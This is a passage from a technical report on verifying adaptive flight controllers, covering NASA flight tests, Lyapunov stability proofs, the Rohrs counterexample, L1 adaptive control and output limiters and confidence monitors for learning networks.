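4. The adaptation gain fell during large, rapid manoeuvres. The new rule divided it by 1 plus a measure of how large the inputs were, so a measure of 3 cut the learning rate to a quarter.
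5. Every weight shrank slightly at each update. With 80 updates a second and a factor of 0.999, for instance, a weight that no error renewed would halve in about nine seconds.

The last change limits runaway growth by making the network forget, but the network also loses some of what it has learned about a lasting failure.

Burken and colleagues compared the old and new networks with the left stabilator locked at trim. In a series of side-to-side banks, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with the old network, and 7 with the new one. The average fine-tracking rating in formation was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old network and 3 with the new one. The new network therefore improved the average from Level 2 to Level 1, meeting the original target for this failure.

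The averages come from very few ratings, and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more. The old network's 5 for roll is the average of pilot A's 3 and pilot B's 7, the kind of average that Cooper and Harper warned against. The roll-rate errors are firmer evidence, although they too come from the jammed stabilator, a failure that the team had studied closely before the redesign.

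The redesign made the system's behaviour easier to predict. When Larson and colleagues fed the pilot's recorded stick movements from one of these flights into the simulator, the simulated aircraft moved almost exactly as the real one had. The outputs of the pitch and roll networks matched too, and only the yaw network's output, which was very small, differed. This agreement matters because no programme can flight-test every failure, so a case for certification would have to rely heavily on simulation.

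### Why NASA turned to simpler laws

NASA's next flights were part of the Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control project, within its aviation safety programme. In April 2009 the project asked for ideas for flight experiments, and that August it discussed the replies at a workshop in Chicago. One of the priorities was to find simple adaptive laws that still worked, because adaptive software was so hard to verify that it was not being used. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues expected simpler laws to be cheaper to verify, less prone to programming mistakes, and more acceptable to manufacturers, airlines and authorities.

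They identified three sources of complexity. Some mathematical operations, such as integration and division, need special protection in software. Each adjustable setting can interact with the others in unforeseen ways. Engineers have to analyse the noise, delay and possible failure of every input and output.

A controller with fewer adaptive parameters could be much easier to check. If an engineer checked 20 values of each parameter, a controller with two parameters would need 400 checks, while the second-generation F-15 system, which had 23 weights, would need a 30-digit number of checks. The 400 checks would cover the learned state space, but they would not show what happens while the parameters are changing.

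The test aircraft was a modified F/A-18. In *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, Pavlock, Larson and Less ask whether a very simple adaptive law could pass traditional flight qualification and still be useful. Five pilots flew the adaptive laws over ten research flights, which ended in January 2011. The baseline controller again used dynamic inversion and fixed gains. The pilot had to switch on the adaptive part, as in an emergency system.

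There were three adaptive laws, which acted only on pitch and roll:

- The basic law (NASA's name was sMRAC) had in effect one adaptive parameter in each axis. It multiplied the measured rate of rotation by the parameter and added the result to the commanded acceleration.
- The damped law (onMRAC) used the same parameters but slowed the learning during large motions and added a term to suppress oscillations in the parameters.
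- The extended law (onMRAC+) added a second parameter in each axis that did not multiply a measured rate, so that it could cancel disturbances such as pitching caused by a roll command.

If an aircraft's pitching should slow by 2 degrees per second squared for each degree per second of rotation, a failure that removes 80 per cent of this damping leaves only 0.4. The basic law can restore the rest by moving its parameter to −1.6. In flight, with pitch damping reduced by 80 per cent, the parameter settled at about −2.

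### What the simpler laws achieved in flight

The engineers tuned the laws for one condition, 240 knots at 25,000 feet. They changed the aerodynamic data inside the baseline controller to simulate two failures. One reduced the pitch damping, and the other reversed the roll damping, so that the simulated air reinforced a roll instead of resisting it. The tests were favourable because each failure corresponded closely to a parameter that the laws could adjust.

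With the loss of pitch damping, all three laws improved the pilots' ratings for acquiring a target in a 2g turn but hardly improved fine tracking. The more complex laws did no better than the basic one. With the loss of roll damping, all three laws improved acquisition, and the extended law brought fine tracking in formation back to Level 1.

A small tracking error did not guarantee good handling. In the pitch test, the damped law reduced pilot A's tracking error to about the level of a healthy aircraft, but pilot A still rated the aircraft 5, compared with 2 for the healthy one. The pilot saw the gunsight move in a figure of eight because the controller was adapting unnecessarily in roll. Researchers usually judge adaptive controllers by tracking error in proofs and simulations, so a good result there may not persuade a test pilot.

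Hanson and colleagues also required that the laws not degrade the handling of a healthy aircraft. The basic and damped laws kept its handling at Level 1, but the extended law did not. Pilot A rated target acquisition 5 with the extended law because the nose kept bobbing. The second pitch parameter was responding to the pilot's commands, which made the aircraft's response unpredictable.

The most serious event happened with the damped law during formation flying with the roll damping reversed. The wingtip vortex of the aircraft ahead pushed steadily on the F/A-18, producing a small roll error that always had the same sign. The learning rule multiplied that error by the roll rate, so each time the aircraft rolled right, the product drove the parameter in the wrong direction. The parameter had started at the ideal value for cancelling the failure, but within a few seconds it passed through zero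 and reached the same size with the opposite sign. This doubled the failure's effect and set off a severe pilot-induced oscillation.

No part of the controller had failed, and wakes are common. Hanson and colleagues proposed filtering out steady signals before they reach the learning rule, which had already worked in pitch. The pilot repeated the task, and the published ratings come from the second attempt, which the pilot may have flown more gently.

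Two further failures mixed pitch and roll. Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, simulated the first by adding the pilot's roll command to the pitch command. Three pilots rated the baseline Level 2 for acquiring a position behind another aircraft. With adaptation, their ratings stayed at Level 2 or improved to Level 1. In fine tracking, the extended law received the same ratings as an aircraft with no failure. The stick recordings support this, since the pilots had to make only about half as much pitch correction when they rolled.

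The second failure, a locked left stabilator as on the F-15, again gave mixed results. Both pilots rated target acquisition Level 2 with every controller. In fine tracking, one pilot rated all the controllers the same and the other preferred the basic law. All three laws greatly reduced the roll error, but the ratings did not improve to match. The baseline had already handled the failure well enough to leave little room for improvement.

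In flight, pilots also found that the nose bobbed while they were moving into position for the tracking task, between the official test points. Pavlock and colleagues explain that the simulator sessions had often skipped these positioning maneuvers.

Schaefer and colleagues estimated the average improvement from adaptation at roughly 50 per cent across both pitch-roll failures, though this figure again relies on averaging Cooper-Harper ratings. They had no measure of complexity to compare with it. They judged that the largest increase in testing probably comes from adding any adaptive law, even the basic one, to a fixed controller. Simplifying the law reduces the later work but does not avoid this initial increase.

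## What a Lyapunov stability proof shows and what it leaves out

Each flight test follows a single path through the learned state space, while a stability proof covers all the paths, as long as its assumptions hold. Designers often also derive the learning rule from the proof, as Rysdyk and Calise did in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities* (2005).

Most of these proofs use a method devised by the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. A marble rolling in a bowl illustrates it. Friction reduces the marble's energy, so we know without calculating its path that it can never climb above a certain height. For a control system, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero when the system is where it should be, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs.

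### One error and one weight

Take a controller with one tracking error *e* and a network with one input *x* and one weight. Let *W* be the weight error, which is the current weight minus the weight that would cancel the inversion error exactly. In simplified form, the tracking equation and the learning rule are

*e*′ = −2*e* + *Wx*

*W*′ = −*Gxe*

The fixed gains shrink the error at a rate of 2 per second, while a wrong weight keeps adding to it. *G* is the adaptation gain. The usual Lyapunov function adds the squares of the two errors:

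*V* = *e*²/2 + *W*²/(2*G*)

Its rate of change is *ee*′ + *WW*′/*G*. Substituting the two equations gives

*V*′ = −2*e*² + *eWx* − *Wxe* = −2*e*²

Designers choose this learning rule because it makes the two terms containing *W* cancel. They do not know *W*, because they do not know the right weight, but the proof works without it. Since −2*e*² is never positive, *V* never grows, whatever the input does. If *e* starts at 0, *W* starts at 4 and *G* is 4, then *V* starts at 2, so the tracking error can never exceed 2 and the weight error can never exceed 4. A little more calculus shows that *e* approaches zero over time if the input stays bounded.

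The proof does not show that the weight becomes correct. Learning stops once *e* is zero, even if *W* is still large and the input just happens to be small. The proof also gives no time limit. With *G* at 4 and *x* held at 0.1, half of the weight error remains after 34 seconds, although *V* falls throughout. Jacklin considers this gap important because a controller that learns too slowly may be useless for the task.

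### Errors that the network cannot fit

A real network never matches the inversion error exactly. Suppose that a residual *d*, never larger than 0.1, is left over. The tracking equation becomes *e*′ = −2*e* + *Wx* + *d*, and the result of the proof becomes

*V*′ = −2*e*² + *ed* ≤ −2|*e*|(|*e*| − 0.05)

This is certain to be negative only while the error is larger than 0.05. When the error is smaller, *V* can grow, and the growth has to come from the weight because *e* is small.

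For example, suppose that the correct weight is zero, *d* stays at 0.1, and the aircraft flies steadily with *x* at only 0.01. The tracking error settles near 0.05, which a pilot might not notice. But the learning rule keeps moving the weight towards −10, where −10 × 0.01 cancels the residual. With *G* at 100, the weight passes −6 in a little over three minutes. If the pilot then manoeuvres and *x* rises to 1, the network adds a correction of −6 to an aircraft that needed almost none. If *x* were smaller during steady flight, the weight would drift more slowly, but towards a value further from zero.

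Designers have four common repairs, each of which has a cost:

- A dead zone stops learning when the error is small. A threshold of 0.06 would prevent the drift in this example. Designers need a reliable figure for the residual, however, and a dead zone that is too wide blocks useful learning, as it did in the F-15's roll axis.
- Sigma modification continually pulls the weight towards zero, by adding −*Gσ* times the weight to the learning rule. With σ at 0.01, the drift stops at −0.05. But if the aircraft really needs a weight of 4, and *x* is 1, the weight settles at 3.92 and a small tracking error remains. With *G* at 100, a weight that no error renews also loses 63 per cent of its value every second.
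- E modification pulls the weight back only while there is an error, like the μ term in the tiltrotor's learning rule. With μ at 0.01, the drift stops at −1. The network keeps what it has learned when the error is zero, but a lasting error with some other cause, such as a disturbance, still makes it forget.
- Projection stops the weight at a limit chosen before flight. With a limit of 5, the drift stops at −5. The designers have to know how large a weight the aircraft could need, and damage may require a larger one.

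After any of these repairs, the proof usually shows only that the errors stay within some bound, not that the tracking error disappears. In *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, Nguyen (2018) describes this trade-off between accuracy and robustness as fundamental and adds that an aircraft whose dynamics change substantially may still become unstable.

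### The price of faster learning

The proof seems to support using a high adaptation gain *G*. If *x* is held at 1 and the system starts with no tracking error and a weight error of 4, *V* starts at 16/(2*G*), so the tracking error can never exceed 4/√*G*. Raising *G* from 4 to 100 cuts this limit from 2 to 0.4.

An engineer would also want to know how much delay the loop can tolerate. In flight, the input is usually part of the aircraft's own motion, which complicates the analysis, but this complication disappears near the settled point when the correct weight is zero. The loop is then *G*/(*s*(*s* + 2)) in control engineers' notation. The 1/*s* represents the learning rule, which accumulates errors, and the 1/(*s* + 2) represents the aircraft with its fixed gains. The adaptation gain, *G*, is the gain of this loop.

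| Adaptation gain *G* | Limit on the error from the proof | Largest error that occurs | Length of one oscillation | Time-delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.1 | 3.6 s | 0.58 s |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.4 s | 0.10 s |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.63 s | 0.02 s |

The proof holds for all three gains, and its bound gets tighter as *G* rises, but the time-delay margin falls almost to zero. The delay between the F-15's computers was 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, which would make the loop in the last row unstable. Faster learning does not settle the aircraft sooner, because the oscillations die away at the same rate in all three cases.

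Nguyen points out that engineers cannot use standard Lyapunov theory to determine how close a system is to instability. Jacklin objects to the usual remedy, tuning the gain by trial and error in simulation, because it does not set test values in advance and the same tests are hard to repeat on the aircraft.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980 control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable for any aircraft of a given form. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues showed that these proofs relied on an assumption that no physical system meets. Their conference papers started an argument that had lasted years by the time they published the journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985).

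The assumption concerned how quickly a system responds to its control. A first-order model starts to change as soon as the control moves, and its response never lags by more than 90 degrees. Real systems also contain actuators, sensors and flexible structures, so at some frequency the lag passes 180 degrees. Rohrs and colleagues simulated the plant (the system under control)

2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229)

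The designer's model contains only the first factor, which responds in about a second. The second factor is a well-damped lag that decays about 15 times faster. The reference model, 3/(*s* + 3), responds in about a third of a second.

The controller multiplied the command by one gain and the measured output by another, and its learning rule adjusted both. For the designer's model, the ideal command gain was 1.5 and the ideal feedback gain was −1. With fixed gains, the complete plant would be stable for feedback gains down to about −17, so the stability margin seemed large.

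In the first test, the command was a constant 0.3 plus a sine wave of amplitude 1.85 at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.5 cycles per second). At this frequency, the complete plant's output lags its input by 180 degrees. The output and both gains grew steadily, and the system became unstable within 20 seconds, although both gains were still well inside the range that is stable for a fixed controller. With a slightly larger sine wave at half that frequency, the system settled.

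The learning rule multiplies the tracking error by the input. When both contain waves of the same frequency, their product has a constant part, just as sin² averages one half. The rule adds up this constant part indefinitely, so the gain keeps rising. At most frequencies the resulting correction opposes the error, but at 16.1 radians per second it arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the error.

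The second type of failure was slower and harder to avoid. Rohrs and colleagues used a constant command of 2 and added a sine wave of amplitude 0.5 at 8 radians per second to the measured output. The output appeared to settle for several minutes while the feedback gain drifted, until the system became unstable. They found the same drift at every disturbance frequency they tried. Halving the disturbance remaining in the output only makes the failure take four times as long. The wake that set off the F/A-18's roll oscillation made a parameter drift in a similar way.

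Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" can guarantee stability.

### What the replies established

In a commentary that the journal printed with the paper, the Swedish control theorist Karl Åström attributed the drift to a lack of information in the commands. A constant command can determine only one gain, but the controller was adjusting two. In the Rohrs example, the output equals a constant command whenever the command gain is 0.5 minus the feedback gain. The pairs 1.5 and −1, 5.5 and −5, and 17.5 and −17 all give zero error, so a small disturbance can push the gains along this line until the system is unstable. A large enough low-frequency sine wave would determine both gains and stop the drift.

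Åström suggested adding a test signal or switching off the learning when commands carry too little information, which he called the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that informative commands can help but warned that, even with them, the system may tolerate only extremely small disturbances. Rohrs, Stein and Åström later co-wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985).

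Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, took a similar view of the field's other failures, including the unpredictable behaviour of the MIT rule and bursting, in which long quiet periods end in sudden oscillation. Anderson argued that engineers would trust adaptive control only if theorists explained each failure and supplied a remedy. After damage, a controller must learn at about the speed at which the aircraft responds. In a passage that Hovakimyan quotes, Anderson warned that learning at this speed is especially difficult because the learning and the aircraft's response can interact and cause instability.

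These replies add conditions to the proofs to answer the claim that adaptive control cannot be made safe. The pilot's commands may or may not be informative, and steady formation flying gave the F-15's roll network very little to learn from. Adding test signals would shake the aircraft. Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues, in *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, rule them out for this kind of controller because they could excite structural vibration and make pilot-induced oscillations more likely.

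Projection can avoid the need for test signals. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used it to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems whose full motion the sensors can measure. A parameter resting on its limit is constant, so the system behaves like an ordinary linear one and linear theory applies. Someone still has to justify the limit and the linear model.

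### Proving that the F-15's learning map settles

A group at West Virginia University applied Lyapunov's method only to the learning network, the dynamic cell structure that recorded corrections on the F-15 in 2003. A proof for a fixed list of weights does not cover this network, which, according to Tech Briefs, adds nodes based on its accumulated error.

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues distinguish three strengths of stability. A system is stable if it stays near its solution when it starts nearby. It is asymptotically stable if it also approaches the solution, and globally asymptotically stable if it does so from any starting point. The group proved global asymptotic stability for the network, provided the data it learns from keep the same pattern.

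A failure in flight changes that pattern. The group therefore also defined four Lyapunov-like functions that measure how far the network's map is from the incoming data, and calculated them while the network learned. When the left stabilator stuck at 3 degrees in a simulated F-15 flight, the functions jumped, then fell back towards zero in about two and a half seconds. They took longer to fall when half of the right aileron was missing.

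Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, derived a way to predict how many learning cycles the network would need to recover from a disturbance of a given size. This addresses the lack of a time limit in the usual proof, but only for the network.

This analysis does not include the aircraft. The network learns from estimates of the aircraft's derivatives, and it can settle exactly on a wrong estimate or settle too late to help the pilot. Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2006), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems*, reasonably call the stability of the learning a "heuristic measure of reliability".

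### L1 adaptive control

Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao developed L1 adaptive control to remove the trade-off between how fast a controller learns and how much delay it tolerates.

First, the software runs a predictor, a model of the aircraft that receives the same control signal as the real one and includes the current estimate of the unknown weight. The learning rule uses the difference between the predicted and measured motion instead of the difference from the reference model. Second, a low-pass filter removes rapid changes from the control signal before it reaches the control surfaces. The aircraft and the predictor both receive the filtered signal, so the filter drops out of the equation for the prediction error and the Lyapunov proof for the learning still works.

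An ordinary adaptive controller is supposed to cancel the whole inversion error at once. Hovakimyan calls this overly ambitious and has the L1 controller cancel only the part that the filter lets through. The guarantee requires the largest possible weight, multiplied by a measure of the uncertainty that the filter leaves uncorrected, to be less than 1. That measure is the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute size of a response over time and gives the method its name.

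In the scalar example, suppose the unknown weight could be anything from −4 to 4. With a simple filter of 4 radians per second, the L1 norm is 0.25 and the product is exactly 1, so the condition just fails. At 8 radians per second the product is 0.63, and at 20 it is 0.31. Once the condition holds, the designers can raise the adaptation gain as far as the computer allows. The difference between the actual response and the one the filter makes achievable shrinks in proportion to 1/√*G*, so quadrupling *G* halves it.

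With very fast learning and a correct weight of zero, the time-delay margin in this example depends only on the filter. The margin is 0.20 seconds with the filter set at 8 radians per second and 0.08 seconds at 20 radians per second. In the ordinary design, it would fall towards zero as *G* rose. This supports the claim that the filtered design separates the speed of learning from robustness.

Xargay and colleagues acknowledge that designers must still trade accuracy against robustness, which they now do by choosing the filter. The limit on the gap between the achievable response and the desired one is proportional to the product divided by 1 minus the product. With a filter bandwidth of 8 radians per second, that factor is 1.7, which makes the limit too loose to guarantee good handling. At 20 radians per second it falls to 0.45, but the delay margin is less than half its value at 8.

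### Does the L1 controller still adapt?

The control theorists Ortega and Panteley objected in 2014 that as the learning gets faster, an L1 controller turns into an ordinary controller with fixed gains and performs no better than one. In the scalar example, with unlimited learning speed and a filter of 8 radians per second, the control signal that holds the aircraft steady becomes −8 times the measured deviation minus 16 times the deviation accumulated over time. This is a proportional-integral controller, and its gains do not depend on the unknown weight.

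Hovakimyan presents much the same property as an advantage. Because the system behaves almost like a linear one, engineers can calculate its margins before flight, and a pilot who doubles a command gets about double the response. For a certifier, this is probably the most useful result in the theory of adaptive control. But it also weakens the case for learning. If a fixed controller has the same response and margins, a manufacturer could certify that instead, without the predictor and learning rule. This objection is weaker for a real L1 controller, which learns at a finite speed and handles several axes, so its benefit over a good fixed design has to be shown in tests.

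### L1 on a subscale airliner

NASA tested the method on AirSTAR, a remotely piloted 5.5 per cent scale model of a jet transport that weighed about 50 pounds and had a wingspan of 82 inches. Because of its small size, it turned 4.26 times as quickly as a full-size airliner. It could fly in conditions too dangerous for a crewed aircraft.

The designers set the filters at a single flight condition, 80 knots at 1,000 feet, to give a time-delay margin of at least 0.1 seconds and a gain margin of 2. They used the same filters across the whole flight envelope, but Xargay and colleagues report that they scheduled the predictor to specify different responses at high speed and at high angles of attack.

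A pilot first flew the controller in a simulator. The pilot had to pitch the aircraft to an angle of attack of 8 degrees within a second and hold it there for two seconds. The engineers gradually removed the aircraft's static stability, its natural tendency to return to a steady angle, by moving part of the elevator the wrong way, which also made that part unavailable for control. The table gives Cooper-Harper ratings where Xargay and colleagues report them.

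| Static stability removed | L1 controller | Fixed-gain controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| 50% | Level 1 | 4 |
| 75% | Level 1 | 5 |
| 100% | 4 | Level 3, close to 10 |

The L1 controller was better once the aircraft had lost half its stability, and the pilot found its response predictable throughout. Xargay and colleagues call the results preliminary because the pilot had no training in the tasks and did not repeat them.

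The flights followed in June and September 2010. Without feedback control, the aircraft tended to roll off abruptly at angles of attack between 13 and 15 degrees, and all three attempts to hold 18 degrees failed. With the L1 controller, the pilot reached and held 18 degrees twice and said the aircraft was well controllable during and after the stall. NASA used the controller to gather aerodynamic data at angles of up to 28 degrees. In one of these flights, the aircraft went past the stall into a departure and was not fully controllable, even with the L1 controller running.

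Another test reduced both pitch stability and roll damping by 125 per cent. The pilot called "knock it off", the signal to stop a test. An engineer switched off the simulated fault, the controller recovered at once, and the pilot flew into an aggressive turn less than ten seconds later. Hovakimyan emphasises the recovery, which matters because a learning controller could have kept correcting for the fault after it was gone. But the controller had not made the faulty aircraft flyable enough for the pilot to continue.

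In offset landings, in which the pilot must line up with the runway late, the L1 controller received a rating of 3 on the normal aircraft, compared with 4 without feedback control. With neutral stability, the ratings were 5 with the controller and 10 without feedback control. With an unstable aircraft, the L1 controller received a 7, which is Level 3. These flights are good evidence that an L1 controller can handle large changes that its designers did not tune for, but weak evidence that learning was necessary, since most of the comparisons are with an aircraft that had no feedback control.

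### Using the proof in a certification case

In 2008 Jacklin thought it "highly possible" that Lyapunov analysis would never provide the assurance needed for certification, though he did not question the mathematics. One reason is that the proof depends on a model of the aircraft, which damage can make inaccurate. Another is that few engineers outside the field can follow such proofs, so a Designated Engineering Representative or an FAA official may give them little weight. Jacklin expected detailed simulation to provide more of that assurance. The 2016 study for the FAA by Wilkinson and colleagues treated stability analysis as one part of the case for certification.

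That is the better judgement, because simulation has the opposite weakness. Nguyen notes that simulations can find problems but can never prove that none remain. A proof can rule out whole classes of failure, such as weights that grow without limit, but only if its assumptions are true of the aircraft. A certifier would have to check at least five of them, and the scalar example shows what each is worth:

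- **Plant structure.** The proof assumes that the unknown part has a form the network can match, to within 0.1 in the example, and that the control can cancel it. The figure of 0.1 holds only for the speeds and angles at which engineers checked it. The Rohrs plant differed from its model only by a fast lag, and that was enough to break the proof.
- **Sign of the control effect.** The learning rule assumes that moving the surface one way always pushes the aircraft the same way. If a flexible wing twisted enough to reverse the effect of an aileron, the errors would grow instead of shrinking. With *G* at 4 they would double every 0.56 seconds, and with *G* at 100 every 0.08 seconds.
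- **Saturation.** The proof assumes that the surfaces deliver whatever the network asks for. If the aircraft needs a correction of 4 and the surfaces can supply only 3, an error of 0.5 remains and the weight keeps moving, by 2 per second with *G* at 4 and by 50 per second with *G* at 100. Limits on the speed of a surface matter too, as they did in the X-15 accident.
- **Sampling.** The equations describe continuous learning, but a computer updates the weights in steps. With *x* at 1, the loop becomes unstable if the interval between updates exceeds 2/*G* seconds. With *G* at 100 the computer must therefore make at least 50 updates a second.
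- **Delay.** The proof assumes none. The time-delay margin has to come from a separate calculation or from tests, and it has to exceed the total delay of the sensors, computers and actuators.

Engineers can check the sampling rate and the delay on the ground for every aircraft of a type. The structure of the plant, the sign of the control effect and the available surface movement are known for a healthy aircraft, but these are the properties that damage is most likely to change. The proof is therefore strongest for an undamaged aircraft, where a gain schedule already works well. Software that checks the assumptions during flight can partly make up for this.

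Newer research has made Lyapunov functions easier to find. Jacklin described a method that replaces much of the trial and error with an algorithm when the model of the aircraft consists of polynomials. More recent methods use a second neural network as the Lyapunov function. In Mobility Engineering's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way*, Sicun Gao, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who did not take part in the work it reports, explains that checking such a function requires solving hard optimisation problems. Gao says the main bottleneck is the size of system these methods can handle, and calls the new work's improvement impressive. An engineer who uses these tools still has to supply the model of the aircraft.

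## Limiters, monitors and search tools around a learning controller

NASA's F-15 team tried to show with Lyapunov methods that its second-generation network would be stable in flight. Burken and Larson (2009) report in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the attempt was "not conclusive". The team flew the network after limiting what its output could do to the aircraft.

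### Why the F-15 needed a limiter

If one of the F-15's four flight control channels failed, the others could outvote it, but the network's separate computer had no backup. Larson and colleagues explain that using a single computer kept the hardware and software simpler but added risk. NASA developed the flight computers' software to Level A and the network's to Level B. The engineers assumed that the network's signal could jump to an extreme value at any moment and stay there, a fault known as a hardover.

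The first protection was a list of flight limits. If the angle of attack left the range from −4 to 12 degrees, for example, or the sideslip angle passed 5 degrees, the flight computers returned to the conventional control laws. In simulation, this protection acted too late after a pitch-up hardover. It disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a roll hardover it never acted, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

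The pilots had asked that no disengagement change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways. The engineers also wanted to keep every structural load below 80 per cent of the design limit. A check on the aircraft's motion could not meet these requirements, since the motion changes only after the surfaces have moved. The team therefore added the floating limiter, which checked the network's commands.

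### How the floating limiter works

The network commands extra acceleration in pitch, roll and yaw, and the flight computers check each command 80 times a second. The limiter has four parts:

- **Outer limits.** A command beyond a fixed maximum disengages the network at once. In pitch the maximum was 300 degrees per second squared.
- **Inner window.** Inside a narrower window, the command can change as fast as the actuators can follow. The window keeps moving to centre itself on the command, but only at a set drift rate.
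- **Rate limit.** When a command reaches the edge of the window, the flight computers pass on only the value at the edge, which moves at the drift rate. They also signal the network to stop learning.
- **Persistence counter.** A counter measures how long the command stays at the edge. After 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw, the flight computers disengage the network and fade over to the conventional control laws in one second.

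The table shows how a limiter would handle two pitch commands, using round numbers of the same order as NASA's. The window extends 50 degrees per second squared either side of its centre and drifts by 50 each second. The outer limits are 300 either way, and the counter allows 0.1 seconds. In the first case, the network slowly retrims an aircraft with a jammed surface. In the second, the network's computer fails and the command jumps to 250.

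| Time (s) | Retrim: command | Retrim: window | Runaway: command | Runaway: window | Runaway: passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −50 to 50 | 0 | −50 to 50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2 | −48 to 52 | 250 | −47.5 to 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | −46 to 54 | 250 | −45 to 55 | 55, then disengages |
| 1 | 40 | −10 to 90 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 120 | 70 to 170 | – | – | – |

The retrim grows by 40 each second, so the window keeps up with it. After three seconds the network is commanding 120, more than twice what the original window allowed, and the limiter has not interfered. In the runaway, the aircraft receives about a fifth of the false command for a tenth of a second. That adds about 5 degrees per second to the pitch rate, compared with 25 for the full command.

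With the same numbers, if a damaged aircraft needed a correction that grew by 100 each second, the command would reach the edge after one second and the network would disengage a tenth of a second later, even though the correction was right. A slow retrim in the wrong direction would pass. The limiter checks the size and speed of a command, not whether it helps. The roll oscillations that pilot B rated 7 happened with the limiter running.

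### The limiter in simulation and flight

To test the limiter, the team simulated each demanding manoeuvre many times, inserting a hardover (a sudden extreme command) half a second later in each run than in the one before. A 20-second manoeuvre therefore needed 40 runs. With the foreplane failure at −0.5, a hardover in level flight produced 11 g without the limiter and about 2.5 g with it. With the left stabilator locked at trim, the figures were 8.5 g and 2.5 g. In the foreplane case, loads on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of the design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80 per cent with it. This is strong evidence that the limiter protects against hardovers, the fault the engineers had assumed.

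The limiter's settings are a weaker point. Before a failure, the pitch and roll windows drifted by only 1 degree per second squared each second. After a failure, the limiter used one drift rate for the first three seconds and another from then on, and Larson and colleagues set these rates separately for each type and size of failure. The final drift rate for the roll window was 500 for a stabilator locked at trim, 850 for one locked at +4 degrees and 100 for the foreplane failures. The engineers could choose the right rates because they had inserted the failure themselves. On an aircraft with real damage, the limiter would need either a diagnosis, which the network was supposed to make unnecessary, or one set of rates loose enough for every failure.

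Even with these settings, the limiter sometimes disengaged the network within a few cycles of the network starting, mostly with the largest simulated failures. The engineers found that this was partly due to the scripted stick movements. When they replayed a human pilot's recorded inputs, the pilot's corrections kept the simulated aircraft within bounds. Bomben and colleagues report that in the 2006 flights the limiter tripped a few times when pilots flew aggressively but never with normal flying technique. Burken and Larson count 14 trips in all.

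The team also tried to run a structural loads model in the flight computers to disengage the network before the airframe was overstressed, but the model needed too much memory. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough either, since engineers had to adjust its limits after comparing it with measured loads. The team instead used the model to plan flights and watch the loads from the control room.

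### An error bar on the network's output

A limiter applies the same bounds whether the network is well or badly trained. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center built a Confidence Tool to estimate how far to trust the network's output at each moment. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describe this estimate as a statistical error bar, a range that should contain the correct value with 95 per cent probability.

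The method is Bayesian. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses the history of the training data to work out how uncertain. For a network with one weight and one basis function β, the calculation reduces to

variance of the output = *s*² + β²*u*²

Here *s* is the typical scatter in the data the network learns from, and *u* is the uncertainty in the weight. The error bar extends about two standard deviations (twice the square root of the variance) either side of the output. If *s* is 0.3, *u* is 0.1 and β is 4, the variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the error bar is ±1. Ten more measurements under the same conditions would cut *u* to about 0.02 and the error bar to about ±0.6, which is close to the minimum the scatter allows. If a failure raised the scatter to 3, the error bar would widen to ±6.

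Simulated F-15 flights showed this pattern. Gupta and Schumann compared a healthy aircraft with two that each had a control surface stuck at a different angle. On the healthy aircraft, the bar widened briefly as the network adjusted to a pilot command. It widened much more after the failures. In the worse failure case, which was close to the limit of stability, the output oscillated widely and the bar stayed very wide. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a foreplane failure at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The bar widened at the failure but was much narrower by the pilot's later commands, although the network was still adapting. For a stabilator failure of 2 degrees, *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) shows high confidence coinciding with small control errors.

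Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, propose using the signal to start and stop learning. They add that a modified version could guarantee a maximum network error for certification. The present calculation is far from such a guarantee, because its 95 per cent range leaves out one case in twenty. To leave out only one case in a billion, engineers would have to widen the range to about six standard deviations and assume that the errors still follow a normal distribution that far out, where they have almost no data.

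Jacklin and colleagues also note that a learning rule can settle on weights that are better than any nearby set but much worse than the best set, and that the tool gives the same high confidence in either case. Confidence is also lowest just after a failure, so if low confidence switched off the learning, the network would stop before it had learned to compensate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

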